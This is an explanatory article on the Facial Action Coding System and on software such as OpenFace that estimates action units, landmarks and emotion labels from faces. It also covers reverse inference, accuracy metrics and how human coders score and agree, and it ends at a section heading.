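# The Facial Action Coding System and the automated reading of emotion and attention from faces

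## From a moving face to a claim about a mind

The Facial Action Coding System (FACS) is a manual for describing the visible movements of the human face. The American psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen published it in 1978. It divides facial movement into numbered action units (AUs), the smallest movements a trained observer can tell apart. In AU12, for example, the lip corners go up, and in AU4 the brows come down. A coder who watches someone smile writes down AU12, perhaps with AU6 for the raised cheeks, and does not judge whether the person is happy.

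Computer programs can estimate action units from ordinary video. OpenFace, a free toolkit popular among researchers, estimates them along with head pose, gaze direction and the positions of facial landmarks (defined points such as the corners of the eyes). Other programs go further and label the face with an emotion or score how attentive the person is. Developers have tried such systems in robots that teach, in cars and in detecting depression. Getting from a camera image to a claim about someone's mind takes several steps, and a mistake can occur at any of them.

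### The chain of inference

Suppose a woman on a video call lowers her brows while a colleague talks, and a program labels her "angry". The program must first find her face in the picture and place landmarks on it, typically 68. At this point it has only located parts of the image, such as the pixels that show her left eyebrow. Poor light, a fringe or a hand on the forehead can shift the landmarks out of place even when the program has found the face correctly.

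The program uses the landmarks to work out how far her head has turned sideways (yaw), nodded (pitch) or tipped towards a shoulder (roll), and uses the pupils to estimate where each eye points. Webcams usually sit above the screen, so when she looks at her colleague's face on the screen, her gaze falls a little below the lens. The program may estimate this correctly, but it would be wrong to conclude from it that she is avoiding her colleague's eyes.

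AU4, by contrast, is a claim that a particular muscle has contracted. In five experiments with 1,517 participants, Witkower and Tracy (2019), in *A Facial-Action Imposter*, found that a neutral face looks more dominant when the head tilts down, because the brows then seem lower and V-shaped although no facial muscle has moved. Witkower, Hill and colleagues (2022), in *Is a downwards head tilt a cross-cultural signal of dominance?*, repeated the test using a computer-generated face and a tilt of only 10 degrees. Their participants were 119 Mayangna adults in Nicaragua, most of whom had never seen an American film. Among them, 84% picked the tilted head as the more dominant, and 72% did so when they could see only the eyes and brows. The judges in these studies were people, but a program receives the same picture, so it can place every landmark correctly and still report AU4 falsely if it does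 not allow for the tilt. According to *Deep Learning for Facial Action Unit Detection Under Large Head Poses*, earlier detectors also became much worse once the head had turned more than 15 to 20 degrees.

Faces also differ at rest, and some people's brows sit low. The OpenFace toolkit (Baltrušaitis, Robinson and Morency, 2016) takes a person's lowest intensity scores over a recording as the zero point, on the assumption that people are not expressive most of the time. This helps with low brows, but it would also tend to erase the frown of someone who frowned throughout the recording.

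Even if AU4 is coded correctly, "angry" is a further claim, because people also lower their brows when they concentrate, fail to understand something, or have the sun in their eyes. In *I'm Not Mad, Just Focused*, Hong, Kulić and Tian (2026) studied this problem with 36 videos of people exchanging objects with a robot while they built a bird feeder. Human observers tended to describe these people in neutral to positive terms such as "focused" or "content". DeepFace, a widely used program for labelling facial emotion, was paired with an object detector, and its output was on average more negative than the observers' descriptions by 0.43 on a scale from −1 to 1. Two versions of Gemini 2.5, a vision-language model (a general AI model that takes images and text and answers in text), were more positive than the observers, by 0.46 and 0.58. Hong and colleagues read this as better agreement with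 the observers' positive tone, though the gap is no smaller. When they restricted Gemini to a single emotion word from a fixed list, it matched the observers about as well as DeepFace did.

Some systems assign emotions without using action units. The newest OpenFace does this from general features of the face rather than from AU scores. Skipping the AU step need not reduce accuracy. Cohn and De la Torre (2014), in *Automated Face Analysis for Affective Computing*, report that programs detected pain about equally well with and without it. But such a system still relies on a link between the look of a face and a state of mind. It also leaves no record of which movement led to the label, so someone who doubts the label "angry" has no AU4 score to check.

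### Movement, perceived emotion and felt emotion

In the video call, three things can be true at once. The woman's brows are down, which is a facial movement. Her colleague thinks she is annoyed, which is a perceived emotion, one that an observer attributes to her. She is absorbed in a difficult spreadsheet and rather enjoying it, and that enjoyment is her felt emotion.

FACS deals only with movement. Rosenberg, in *FACS Background*, notes that researchers often prefer the term "facial event" to "facial expression", because "expression" implies that the face is showing an inner state, and most facial behaviour probably isn't. Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019), in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, likewise recommend writing "scowl" rather than "expression of anger" unless good evidence ties the movement to the feeling.

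Most emotion software learns from labels that observers supplied, so it learns to predict perceived emotion. The similarity scores in the robot study, for example, measure how close a program comes to what observers wrote. Observers can agree with each other and still be wrong. In *Context Reconsidered*, Barrett uses a photograph of the tennis player Serena Williams, whose face in close-up gives little hint that she is celebrating a win over her sister Venus at the 2008 US Open. A program that reproduced the common impression of the close-up would score well against the labels but fail to identify her triumph.

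Going from the movement to the feeling is what Barrett and colleagues call a reverse inference. Psychologists often study the forward direction: how likely is a scowl, given that someone is angry? The user of a program needs the opposite, the probability of anger given a scowl. Bayes' rule connects them:

p(anger | scowl) = p(scowl | anger) × p(anger) ÷ p(scowl)

An invented example, which divides the woman's calls over a month into 1,000 moments, shows how much the two can differ. She is angry in 50 moments and scowls in 15 of them. In the other 950, she scowls in 95, because she is thinking or cannot read a slide. She is three times as likely to scowl when she is angry (30% against 10%), but only 15 of her 110 scowls, about 14%, occur when she is angry.

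### Attention and engagement

Programs that score attention must also infer a mental state from visible behavior. Attention is the selective processing of some information over other information. Gaze is an imperfect clue to it, since a student can stare at a slide while planning dinner, or listen to every word while looking at the ceiling. Engagement is broader and includes interest, effort and involvement in a task. Researchers measure it in different ways, and it is not clear that these measures capture the same thing.

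Some studies rate engagement from how a student looks. *Zero-Shot Vision-Language Models for Classroom Engagement Recognition* (2026) includes a scale from 0 to 3, on which looking away or yawning scores 0 and leaning forward or showing curiosity scores 3. *Vision Large Language Models Are Good Noise Handlers in Engagement Analysis* (2025) uses a questionnaire with five items on gaze and attention, four on facial expression and three on posture. Others ask the learner. *EduGage* (2026) paused a lecture video about once a minute and had participants report how hard it had been to pay attention, from 1 (effortless) to 5 (a conscious struggle). *DIPSER* (2025) combines the two approaches, with attention ratings from four experts and one from the student.

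The choice affects what number the woman in the call would get for "engagement". If she leans in and frowns with the effort of following, she would probably get a 3 on the classroom scale, while her own answer to the *EduGage* question might be a 5, at the struggling end of that scale.

### From electrodes to OpenFace

Attempts to break facial movement into separate actions are older than computing. In 1862 the French neurologist Guillaume Duchenne published photographs of people whose facial muscles he had contracted with electric current. Charles Darwin drew on those photographs for *The Expression of the Emotions in Man and Animals* (1872), which describes expressions for more than 30 emotions. Nearly a century later, the Swedish anatomist Carl-Herman Hjortsjö worked out units of facial action from the muscle groups that produce them. Ekman and Friesen built their manual on this work,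 dated 1970, according to *Facial Action Coding System*, a web page from the manual's publisher, Paul Ekman Group. They published the manual in 1978 and revised it with Joseph Hager in 2002. The publisher says coders should now use only the 2002 edition.

Rosenberg estimates that scoring one minute of behaviour by hand takes about 100 minutes, which gave researchers a strong reason to automate it. Computer scientists had begun working on faces in the 1970s, at first to identify people. In 1991 Kenji Mase used optical flow, the apparent motion of points between one video frame and the next, to estimate the activity of some facial muscles. In 1992 Ekman, Thomas Huang and Terrence Sejnowski organised a workshop that brought psychologists and computer scientists together. The early programs mostly sorted posed expressions. By 2011 the field had a public competition, the Facial Expression Recognition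 and Analysis challenge, which 15 teams entered. Its videos still differed from everyday behaviour because they showed ten trained actors portraying emotions.

Much of the software at that time was commercial. Buyers often could not learn how it worked, and when a company withdrew a product, as happened with one called FACET, nobody could repeat the studies that had relied on it. Baltrušaitis, Robinson and Morency released OpenFace in 2016 as the first open-source tool to combine landmarks, head pose, gaze and action units. It covered 18 AUs and ran on an ordinary webcam. (A face-recognition library from Carnegie Mellon University, also from 2016, has the same name.) The first version worked poorly on faces that were turned away, partly hidden or badly lit. In *OpenFace 2.0* (2018), Baltrušaitis, Zadeh and colleagues replaced the face detector and the landmark method to handle such faces.

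In *OpenFace 3.0*, Hu, Mathur and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the toolkit around a single neural network whose features serve several tasks. They list its outputs as landmarks, action units, gaze and, for the first time, emotion, given as one of eight labels. The list omits head pose, which both earlier versions estimated. The emotion label extends the toolkit from describing what faces do to suggesting what their movements might mean.

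### Two views of emotional expression

Whether an emotion label for a face can be right depends on how emotions and facial expressions are related, and psychologists disagree about this. On the basic-emotion view, which developed from Ekman's work, emotions such as anger, fear and happiness each have a typical facial configuration, and actual expressions vary somewhat around it. Its supporters attribute larger departures, such as smiling in anger, to separate processes like social rules about which emotions people may show.

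On the context view, expressions of the same emotion inherently vary with the situation, the person's bodily state and the culture, so anger has no standard facial expression. On this view, a scowl may accompany anger, confusion or concentration, and an observer has to know the circumstances to tell which.

There is evidence for both sides. Facial movements largely shared their meaning across the cultures compared in *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, but the actors in *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* portrayed most emotions with varied facial expressions.

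### How researchers measure accuracy

The 1,000 invented moments can illustrate the handful of measures that papers on facial analysis use. If a program detects scowls perfectly and labels each one "angry", it correctly labels 15 angry moments, mislabels 95 others as angry, and misses 35 angry moments.

| Measure | What it tells | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all moments with the right label | 0.87 |
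| Precision | Share of "angry" labels that are right | 15 ÷ 110 = 0.14 |
| Recall | Share of angry moments that the program finds | 15 ÷ 50 = 0.30 |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall, low if either is low | 0.19 |
| AUC | Chance that a random angry moment gets a higher score than a random other one, counting ties as half; guessing gives 0.5 | 0.60 |
| Kappa | Agreement beyond chance, as a share of the most that is possible | 0.13 |

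Because anger is rare, accuracy makes the program look better than it is. A program that never used the label "angry" would have an accuracy of 0.95. Kappa corrects for this by accounting for how often two sets of labels would agree by chance. Here, chance agreement is 85.1% and observed agreement is only slightly higher, at 87%, so kappa is (0.87 − 0.851) ÷ (1 − 0.851) = 0.13. The program that never used the label "angry" would have a kappa of zero. Researchers also use kappa to compare two human coders.

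F1 is the usual score for action units, and it depends on how common the movement is. If the woman were angry in 300 of the 1,000 moments and scowled at the same rates as before, F1 would rise from 0.19 to 0.39 with no improvement in the program, while AUC would stay at 0.60. Cohn and De la Torre therefore warn against comparing F1 scores between a frequent action such as AU12 and a rare one such as AU11, or between video collections that differ in how much people move their faces.

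In the 2011 competition, the best team reached an average F1 of 0.63 over 12 action units. On DISFA, a collection of videos of people watching emotional film clips, Hu and colleagues report 0.50 for OpenFace 2.0 and between 0.56 and 0.60 for OpenFace 3.0, depending on how they trained it. A perfect score would be 1, but researchers test these programs against human judgements. Cohn and De la Torre point out that, without a figure for how well the human coders agreed with each other, it is hard to know how much of the 2011 shortfall came from errors in their coding.

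## How human coders score a face with FACS

Programs that detect action units learn from video that people have scored by hand, and researchers test them on other hand-scored video. If coders overlooked half the lowered brows, a program trained on their scores would tend to overlook them too, and a test against the same coders' scores would not reveal the problem.

### What counts as an action unit

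*Automated Face Analysis for Affective Computing* reports that researchers found the action units by comparing images of different expressions, recording the electrical activity of facial muscles, and stimulating muscles with current to see how the face changed. Ekman and Friesen also worked from photographs of their own faces. They shuffled the photographs so that they would not know which muscle had produced each facial change, then checked whether they could identify the muscle from appearance alone.

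The resulting units do not match the muscles one for one, which is why they are "action" units and not "muscle" units. The frontalis, the muscle of the forehead, can lift the inner end of the eyebrow without the outer end, so it has two units, AU1 and AU2. Three other muscles draw the brows down and together, but they seem to act at the same time, so they share AU4. (Both examples come from UCSD's *face detection*, a web page from the University of California, San Diego.)

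*Comprehensive Database for Facial Expression Analysis* (Kanade, Cohn and Tian, 2000) lists the units with their muscles and visible effects. The table below covers the main ones and mostly follows that list.

| AU | Name | Muscle | Visible change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Upper face** | | | |
| 1 | Inner brow raiser | Frontalis, inner part | Inner ends of the eyebrows go up |
| 2 | Outer brow raiser | Frontalis, outer part | Outer ends of the eyebrows go up |
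| 4 | Brow lowerer | Corrugator supercilii, depressor supercilii, depressor glabellae | Brows move down and together |
| 5 | Upper lid raiser | Levator palpebrae superioris | Eyes widen |
| 6 | Cheek raiser | Orbicularis oculi, outer part | Cheeks rise, eyes narrow, wrinkles form beside the eyes |
| 7 | Lid tightener | Orbicularis oculi, inner part | Lower lids rise and eyes narrow |
| 43 | Eyes closed | Levator palpebrae superioris relaxes; orbicularis oculi, inner part | Lids close |
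| 45 | Blink | As for AU43 | Lids close and reopen quickly |
| **Lower face** | | | |
| 9 | Nose wrinkler | Levator labii superioris alaeque nasi | Nose wrinkles and upper lip rises |
| 10 | Upper lip raiser | Levator labii superioris | Upper lip rises, furrow from nose to mouth deepens |
| 12 | Lip corner puller | Zygomaticus major | Lip corners go up and outwards |
| 14 | Dimpler | Buccinator | Lip corners tighten, cheeks press against the teeth |
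| 15 | Lip corner depressor | Depressor anguli oris | Lip corners go down |
| 17 | Chin raiser | Mentalis | Skin of the chin goes up |
| 20 | Lip stretcher | Risorius with platysma | Lip corners move sideways |
| 23 | Lip tightener | Orbicularis oris | Lips tighten |
| 24 | Lip pressor | Orbicularis oris | Lips press together |
| 25 | Lips part | Depressor labii inferioris, or relaxation of mentalis or orbicularis oris | Lips part |
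| 26 | Jaw drop | Masseter and other jaw muscles relax | Jaw drops |
| 27 | Mouth stretch | Pterygoids and digastric | Mouth stretches open |

Some action units (AUs) are hard to tell apart. AU6 and AU7 both narrow the eyes, and a coder separates them by looking for wrinkles at the outer corners, which only AU6 causes. AU14 hardly changes the shape of the mouth, so the coder has to look for a small pouch of skin beside the lip corner.

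Sources differ on which muscles produce some action units. Kanade and colleagues assign AU11, which deepens the furrow between nose and mouth, to the levator anguli oris, and AU13, which puffs the cheeks, to the zygomaticus minor. Ekman and Friesen assign these two muscles the other way round. Coders can still score both units because they identify a unit by changes in the skin.

FACS also has codes for the head and eyes. Codes 51 and 52 stand for a head turned left or right, 53 and 54 for a head tipped up or down, 55 and 56 for a tilt to the left or right shoulder, and 57 and 58 for a head pushed forward or drawn back. For the eyes, 61 to 64 stand for a turn left, right, up or down, and 65 and 66 for eyes that diverge or cross. These codes let a human coder avoid mistaking a lowered head for lowered brows (AU4). A coder would score the neutral, downward-tilted faces that Witkower and colleagues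 showed to their participants as 54, without AU4.

### Why the published counts differ

Some sources give the number of action units as 44 and others as 58. Kanade and colleagues count 44. FACS specifies the muscles responsible for 30 of these, but not for the other 14, a mixed group that includes sticking out the tongue (19), biting the lip (32) and blowing out air (33). Adding the eight codes for head position and the six for eye position gives 58.

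The number of action units also depends on the edition of FACS. In *Automated Face Analysis for Affective Computing*, Cohn and De la Torre give a range of 33 to 44, plus a large number of "action descriptors". Much of the difference arises because some editions classify movements such as lip biting as action units and others classify them as action descriptors. The first OpenFace estimated 18 action units, about two fifths of the total if an edition has 44.

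### The coding procedure

A coder scores changes from the face at rest, so a man whose brows naturally sit low does not get an AU4 for them. The certification test applies this rule strictly. Under Paul Ekman Group's *FACS Final Test Instructions*, candidates ignore any movement already present in the first frame of a clip unless it becomes stronger, so someone who frowns steadily throughout gets no AU4. OpenFace can miss a constant frown in a similar way.

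The coder watches the clip at normal speed, writes down a first impression, and then goes through the clip in slow motion and frame by frame. According to the test instructions, very brief or weak movements may be almost impossible to find in slow motion until the coder has spotted them at full speed.

The coder then lists candidate units and checks them against the manual's descriptions of combinations. In some combinations, such as a smile with parted lips (12+25), each unit looks the same as it does alone, but in others one unit changes the look of another. AU12 pulls the lip corners up and AU15 pulls them down, so when both occur, as they often do in embarrassment, the corners may hardly rise. The result also depends on whether the two muscles contract together or one after the other. In 1+4, the inner ends of the brows rise and draw together, so a coder who expects AU4 always to lower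 the brows could miss it. A strong AU12 pushes up the cheeks by itself, so the coder cannot infer AU6 from raised cheeks alone.

Such checks take up much of a coder's effort because there are so many combinations of action units. Cohn, Zlochower and colleagues reported in *Automated face analysis by feature point tracking has high concurrent validity* (1999) that researchers had observed more than 7,000.

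Once the units are settled, the coder gives each one a letter for its intensity:

- A: a trace
- B: slight
- C: marked or pronounced
- D: severe or extreme
- E: maximum

Of the five intensity levels, C and D each cover a wide part of the range, while A, B and E are narrow. Researchers often convert the letters to the numbers 1 to 5, and most software that estimates intensity uses a scale from 0 to 5. Averaging these numbers wrongly treats the step from A to B as equal to the step from C to D.

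The 2002 edition extended intensity scoring to movements that coders had sorted into separate types. Before the revision, Kanade and colleagues recorded a smile with an open mouth as 12+25, 12+26 or 12+27, depending on how far the lips had parted and the jaw had dropped. Since 2002, coders have graded AUs 25, 26 and 27 from A to E. The revision did the same for AUs 41, 42 and 43, which had been separate codes for a drooping lid, an eye narrowed to a slit and a closed eye. Studies from before and after 2002 can therefore use different codes for the same open mouth or half-closed eye.

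If a movement occurs on one side only, the coder adds an L or an R, so a smile on the left side becomes L12. Asymmetry is worth recording because deliberate movements tend to be less symmetrical than spontaneous ones. For timing, the coder notes the frames in which the movement begins (onset), is strongest (apex) and ends (offset). The intensity letter usually refers to the apex.

Talking makes scoring harder because speech uses many of the same muscles. Under the test instructions, candidates write 50 for speech and ignore AUs 25, 26 and 27 while the person is speaking. Other movements of the lips and chin, such as AU14 or AU24, count only if they last longer than one syllable or reach their apex in a pause. Otherwise, they may just be part of pronouncing a word.

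### One face in full

Suppose the woman on the video call learns that her report is due tomorrow. Her eyebrows go up and her mouth falls open for about a second. The recording has 30 frames per second, and her face is at rest when the clip begins.

The coder starts with the forehead. Horizontal wrinkles run across its whole width and both ends of each eyebrow have risen, so the coder records AU1 and AU2. The coder leaves out AU4 because the brows have not moved closer together and there are no vertical wrinkles between them. Both recorded units get a C because the brows have clearly risen but could go a good deal higher.

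Her eyes look wider. Raised brows can give that impression by lifting the skin above the eye, so the coder steps through the frames to check the upper lid. It has risen a little and uncovered more of the white above the iris, so the coder scores AU5 (upper lid raiser) at intensity B.

Her jaw has dropped as if the muscles that hold it up had relaxed. Nothing is stretching the mouth open, so this is AU26, not AU27. Her lip corners have not moved sideways or up, which rules out AU20 and AU12.

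In the notation common before 2002, the score is 1C+2C+5B+26. A coder who follows the 2002 edition also gives the jaw drop an intensity letter and scores the parted lips separately as AU25. The coder also records the timing, with onset at frame 40, apex at frame 52 and offset at frame 85. The movement took 0.4 seconds to reach its peak and 1.5 seconds in all. If her head had tipped back within a few frames of the apex, the coder would have added the code 53.

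Many psychologists regard this combination as typical of surprise, but the word "surprise" has no place in the score.

### Agreement and the certification test

Suppose two coders score another clip separately. One writes 1+2+5+25 and the other 1+2+25+26. FACS coders usually measure how well they agree with this index:

agreement = 2 × number of units both coders scored ÷ total number of units in the two scores

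Both coders scored AUs 1, 2 and 25. Each coder scored four units, so the total is eight, and the agreement is 2 × 3 ÷ 8 = 0.75.

The formula is the same as for F1, with one coder's list in place of the correct answers. This helps in judging software because it puts people and programs on a similar scale, but comparing their scores directly would be misleading. The index covers all the units in one short event, while researchers usually compute a program's F1 for one unit at a time over thousands of frames. The index also doesn't correct for chance agreement, and in this simple form it ignores intensity and timing.

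To pass the FACS Final Test, a candidate must reach an agreement of at least 0.70 with the reference scores. If the other list were the answer key, the coder who wrote 1+2+25+26 would reach that threshold on this clip, despite missing AU5 and adding an AU26 that was not there. If the coder had missed two of the four units and added two that were not there, the index would fall to 0.50.

The test has 34 video clips in which people talk while their faces move. Candidates grade every AU from A to E, but score head and eye positions only on certain clips, and they skip blinks to save time. According to the instructions, candidates should spend no more than 20 minutes on a clip, and many clips should take less than ten. They then review all the clips, at about ten an hour. At 20 minutes a clip, the scoring would take more than 11 hours and the review over three more.

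According to Paul Ekman Group, the test is the only available standard of proficiency, and nobody should claim to be able to code in FACS without passing it. The company adds that passing shows only that a person can recognise the units, and that scoring real-life behaviour reliably takes further practice.

### How well trained coders agree

Coders agree well when they score posed facial expressions. In their 1999 study, Cohn, Zlochower and colleagues filmed 100 students performing 23 facial displays after an experimenter demonstrated each one. A second certified coder scored 17% of the material, and the mean kappa for agreement between coders was 0.86.

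Kanade and colleagues had coders score 1,917 video sequences of posed displays from 182 adults, and a second coder checked about 15% of them. Mean kappa was 0.82 for the action units present at the apex and 0.75 for frame-by-frame scoring. Frame-by-frame agreement was probably lower because coders can agree that someone smiled but disagree about the frame in which the smile began.

Posed displays like these begin and end with a neutral face, and the people in them are trying to make a visible movement, but everyday behaviour is messier. *A psychometric evaluation of the Facial Action Coding System* (Sayette, Cohn and colleagues, 2001) tested whether coders can also agree on spontaneous expressions. The recordings came from three laboratory experiments designed to provoke a wide range of emotions, in which participants smelled odours, went through a socially stressful situation, or encountered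 cues that can make smokers crave nicotine. Two certified coders independently scored whether each action unit occurred, how strong it was and when it happened. Overall, their agreement was good to excellent on all three measures, and also for combinations of units associated with particular emotions.

Overall agreement can hide low agreement on particular movements, however. *A Comparative Study of Alternative FACS Coding Algorithms*, by Cohn, Kanade and colleagues (2002), used videos of 20 young men under interrogation. Some had stolen $50 as part of the experiment, and all of them could earn money if they were believed and expected a fairly severe punishment if they weren't. A certified coder at Rutgers University scored a minute of behaviour for each of ten men and the brow movements of seven more, and coders from the Pittsburgh group checked the scores. The two teams agreed on 95% of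 the blinks and 77% of the raised brows, but only 52% of the lowered brows.

Blinks are quick but hard to mistake for anything else, whereas the lowered brows in these videos were faint. Only two of the 13 cases that the teams agreed on were stronger than B, and at such low intensities the wrinkles that help a coder often did not form. The men were also talking and sitting at an angle to the camera. The sample is small, and the category included wrinkled noses (AU9) along with AU4, so 52% is not a general figure for how well coders recognise AU4. But it suggests that the good results of Sayette and colleagues may not carry over to weak movements in conversation, such as the one that the "angry" label on the video call depends on.

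Disagreement about intensity does not always matter. Cohn and De la Torre distinguish agreement, in which two coders give the same score, from consistency, in which their scores rise and fall together. If one coder always grades a smile one letter higher than the other, they never agree but are perfectly consistent. A researcher who wants to know whether a patient smiles more strongly after treatment can use either coder's scores, as long as the same coder scores the recordings from before and after. But if a program learns from a mixture of the two coders' scores, the difference between them adds noise to its training data.

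Coders can also change their standards without noticing. To guard against this drift, Kanade and colleagues recommend that a second person score 15% to 20% of the material and that coders periodically check themselves against a common standard.

### What manual coding costs

The FACS manual has 527 pages, and the accompanying Investigator's Guide has another 197. Paul Ekman Group estimates that learning the system on one's own takes 50 to 100 hours of reading and practice, and closer to 50 for someone who studies two hours a day, five days a week. Learners practise making each movement on their own faces as well as recognising it on others. The company also endorses a five-day workshop taught by Erika Rosenberg.

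Training takes less time than scoring. At Rosenberg's average of 100 minutes per minute of video, a study with 50 participants and five minutes of video each would take about 417 hours to code, or more than ten working weeks. Double-scoring 15% to 20% of the material would add roughly 60 to 80 hours. The rate depends on how much the faces move and how complete the coding has to be, and Cohn, Zlochower and colleagues cite up to ten hours per minute of video. At that rate, the same study would take 2,500 hours.

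They argue that this labour pushes researchers towards fewer participants and shorter recordings, which makes their findings harder to generalise. It also affects software, because training video with AU labels needs the same human coding.

To save time, a researcher can score only a few units, or score only the apex of each movement, which loses the information on timing. With EMFACS, a selective form of the system, the coder scans the video for combinations that may relate to emotion and scores only those events. Paul Ekman Group notes that coders can find it harder to agree this way, since they have to agree on which events to score as well as how to score them. MAX, a rival system that the psychologist Carroll Izard published in 1983, covers only movements thought to relate to emotion. It doesn't distinguish between raising the inner ends of the brows (AU1) and raising the outer ends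 (AU2).

### What FACS leaves out

FACS covers only movements that an observer can see. Electrodes on the face can detect muscle contractions too weak to shift the skin, but a coder cannot score them. Blushing, turning pale, sweating and tears are visible but have no action unit because they are not movements. When a hand or a scarf hides part of the face, the coder can enter a code for brows, eyes or a lower face that is out of view.

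FACS is also designed to leave out meaning. Cohn and De la Torre call it a "sign-based" method, because coders record visible signs and researchers investigate afterwards how these relate to emotion. In a "message-based" method, observers name the emotion directly. This is quicker, but their interpretation becomes part of the data, and nobody can later separate it from what the face did. A coder who scores the woman's lowered brows as AU4 doesn't have to decide whether she is annoyed or concentrating, while an observer who writes "angry" does.

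A full FACS record can also preserve details that help with interpretation later. Cohn and De la Torre report that people are more likely to see a smile as polite if it is short and has a single peak, and that a smile conveys embarrassment when the head goes down and turns to the side. Both smiles contain AU12, so a reader can tell them apart from the record only if the coder also noted the timing and head position.

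## Finding the face and its landmarks

A human coder sees at once where a person's eyebrows are, but a program first has to find the face and its landmarks. To place the landmarks, OpenFace 2.0 fits a flexible model of a whole face to the picture, while OpenFace 3.0 uses a neural network to map where each landmark is likely to be.

### Detecting the face

A face detector outputs a rectangle around each face. The first version of OpenFace used the detector from dlib, a free software library, and version 2.0 uses a neural network called MTCNN. *Convolutional Experts Network for Facial Landmark Detection* (Zadeh, Baltrušaitis and Morency, 2016) introduced the landmark method used in version 2.0. It reports that MTCNN found the face in 96% of the images in Menpo, a collection in which about a quarter of the faces are in profile.

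OpenFace 3.0 uses a detector from *RetinaFace* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2019), designed to find faces of very different sizes in a single pass. The detector's full version covers a 640 × 640 pixel picture with 102,300 overlapping squares, from 16 to 406 pixels wide. For each square, the network estimates how likely it is to contain a face, how to adjust the square to fit the face, and where the eye centres, nose tip and mouth corners are.

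Deng and colleagues also trained a light version, which takes up 1 megabyte instead of 262. On the hardest part of WIDER FACE, a benchmark with many tiny faces, the light version had an average precision (a score that combines precision and recall over all thresholds) of 78.2%, compared with 91.8% for the full version. OpenFace 3.0 uses the light version, which can process 60 webcam-sized images a second on a single processor thread. The lower accuracy probably matters little for someone who fills the screen on a video call, but it could matter for pupils at the back of a classroom.

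### OpenFace 2.0: fitting a model of a face

Version 2.0 relies on a point distribution model, a statistical summary of how the landmarks on a face are arranged and how they tend to move together. Its developers built the model from two collections of photographs with 68 marked landmarks per face. It contains an average position for each landmark in three dimensions and a set of "modes", or patterns of joint movement. One mode might lower the chin and the lower lip together, for example. The model gives the position of landmark i in the image as

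xᵢ = s · R₂D · (x̄ᵢ + Φᵢq) + t

where

- x̄ᵢ is the landmark's average position in three dimensions
- Φᵢ is a matrix that specifies how far each mode moves this landmark
- q is a list of 34 numbers, one for the strength of each mode in this face
- R₂D rotates the head and then drops the depth coordinate
- s sets the size of the face in the image
- t shifts it across and down

The 34 numbers in q are the non-rigid parameters. Six more parameters are rigid: one for size, three for rotation and two for the shift. Together, these 40 numbers determine all 136 landmark coordinates, so the landmarks cannot move independently of one another.

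Suppose the woman faces the camera and the average position of one lip corner is 25 units to the right of the model's centre and 30 below it. A smile-like mode with a strength of 2 moves the corner 4 units outwards and 6 up, to (29, 24). Scaling by 1.5 gives (43.5, 36), and a shift of (300, 200) puts the lip corner at pixel (343.5, 236).

The program finds the right 40 numbers using evidence from "patch experts", small neural networks that examine the picture around the current estimate of a landmark and give each pixel a probability of being the right place. The end of an eyebrow looks different under a fringe or behind glasses, so each network combines several detectors for different appearances. When Zadeh and colleagues removed the constraint that makes the network work as a mixture of detectors, the squared correlation between its output and the correct answer fell from 0.64 to 0.24.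 They trained separate patch experts for seven head orientations and four face sizes.

The program then looks for the parameters p that minimise

R(p) − Σ Dᵢ(xᵢ)

Here Dᵢ is the patch expert's score for landmark i at its current position, and R is a penalty that grows as the face shape departs from the average. At each step the program calculates the direction in which each patch expert's probabilities would move its landmark, and updates all the landmarks together. If the edge of the woman's fringe resembles an eyebrow, one patch expert may assign the highest probability to the wrong spot, but moving a single brow point there would distort the face shape and raise the penalty. The penalty can also pull the landmarks of an unusual face or extreme expression too close to the average.

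The search can also settle on a poor solution if it starts too far from the right one. For difficult still images, the program can try 11 starting positions, including one facing forwards and others turned, nodded or tilted by set angles, up to a full profile on either side. It tries them at a coarse scale first and stops as soon as one fits well enough. If none does, it refines the best three and keeps the one that fits best. Baltrušaitis and colleagues report that stopping early made this step four times faster.

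In video, the program starts from the landmarks in the previous frame. This saves time, but small errors can build up until the landmarks drift off the face. If the woman leaves her chair, they may settle on the curtain behind her. A small neural network therefore checks whether the landmarks still fit a face, and if they don't, the program runs the face detector again. For the 2016 version of this check, Baltrušaitis and colleagues trained a network to estimate the size of the error, using faces with correct landmarks and faces with randomly shifted ones.

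### OpenFace 3.0: a heatmap for each landmark

Version 3.0 finds landmarks without an explicit model of face shape. It detects and aligns the face, then passes the image through four "hourglass" networks in a row. Each network shrinks the image, which brings distant parts of the face into view together, then enlarges it to recover detail. It then produces one heatmap per landmark, a grid of probabilities for where that landmark is.

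The obvious way to read a heatmap is to take the cell with the highest probability. But in the design that OpenFace 3.0 follows, from Zhou, Li and colleagues (2023), in *STAR Loss*, the face image is 256 pixels wide and the heatmap only 64 cells, so this would locate a landmark only to the nearest four pixels. Instead, the program uses a "soft-argmax", which averages the positions of all the cells, weighted by their probabilities:

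μ = Σ hᵢyᵢ

where hᵢ is the probability in cell i and yᵢ is the position of that cell. If columns 10, 11 and 12 have probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the landmark is at 11.1. The average also changes smoothly with the probabilities, which lets developers train the network directly on the error in the final coordinates.

Averaging can misplace a landmark when a heatmap has two peaks. *Heatmap Regression without Soft-Argmax for Facial Landmark Detection* (Yang and Yeh, 2025) gives the example of equal peaks at positions 0 and 4, for which the soft-argmax is 2. If one peak were on the woman's eyebrow and the other on the frame of her glasses, the program would put the landmark on the bare skin between them.

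Inconsistent training labels are another difficulty. Annotators can agree on where the corner of an eye is, but the landmarks along the jaw are only meant to be evenly spaced, and nothing on the skin marks their exact positions. Two annotators will both put a point on the edge of the face, but one may put it slightly further along the jaw. An ordinary loss (the error score that training reduces) penalises errors along the edge as much as errors away from it, so the network also learns from the annotators' arbitrary choices.

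The STAR loss of Zhou and colleagues splits the error into two directions:

loss = d(v₁ᵀ(y − μ)) ÷ √λ₁ + d(v₂ᵀ(y − μ)) ÷ √λ₂

Here y is the annotator's point, μ is the network's estimate and d is a measure of distance. The heatmap spreads out most in the direction v₁, and v₂ is at right angles to it. The variances λ₁ and λ₂ measure the spread in each direction. For a jaw landmark, the heatmap usually stretches along the jaw. If its standard deviation is 3 cells along the jaw and 1 cell across it, an error of 3 cells adds 1 to the loss if it is along the jaw but 3 if it is across it (taking d as the plain distance). Because larger variances reduce the loss, a network could lower it by blurring all its heatmaps. Zhou and colleagues therefore added a penalty for large variances. Without this penalty, the new loss did worse than an ordinary one.

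### Measuring the error

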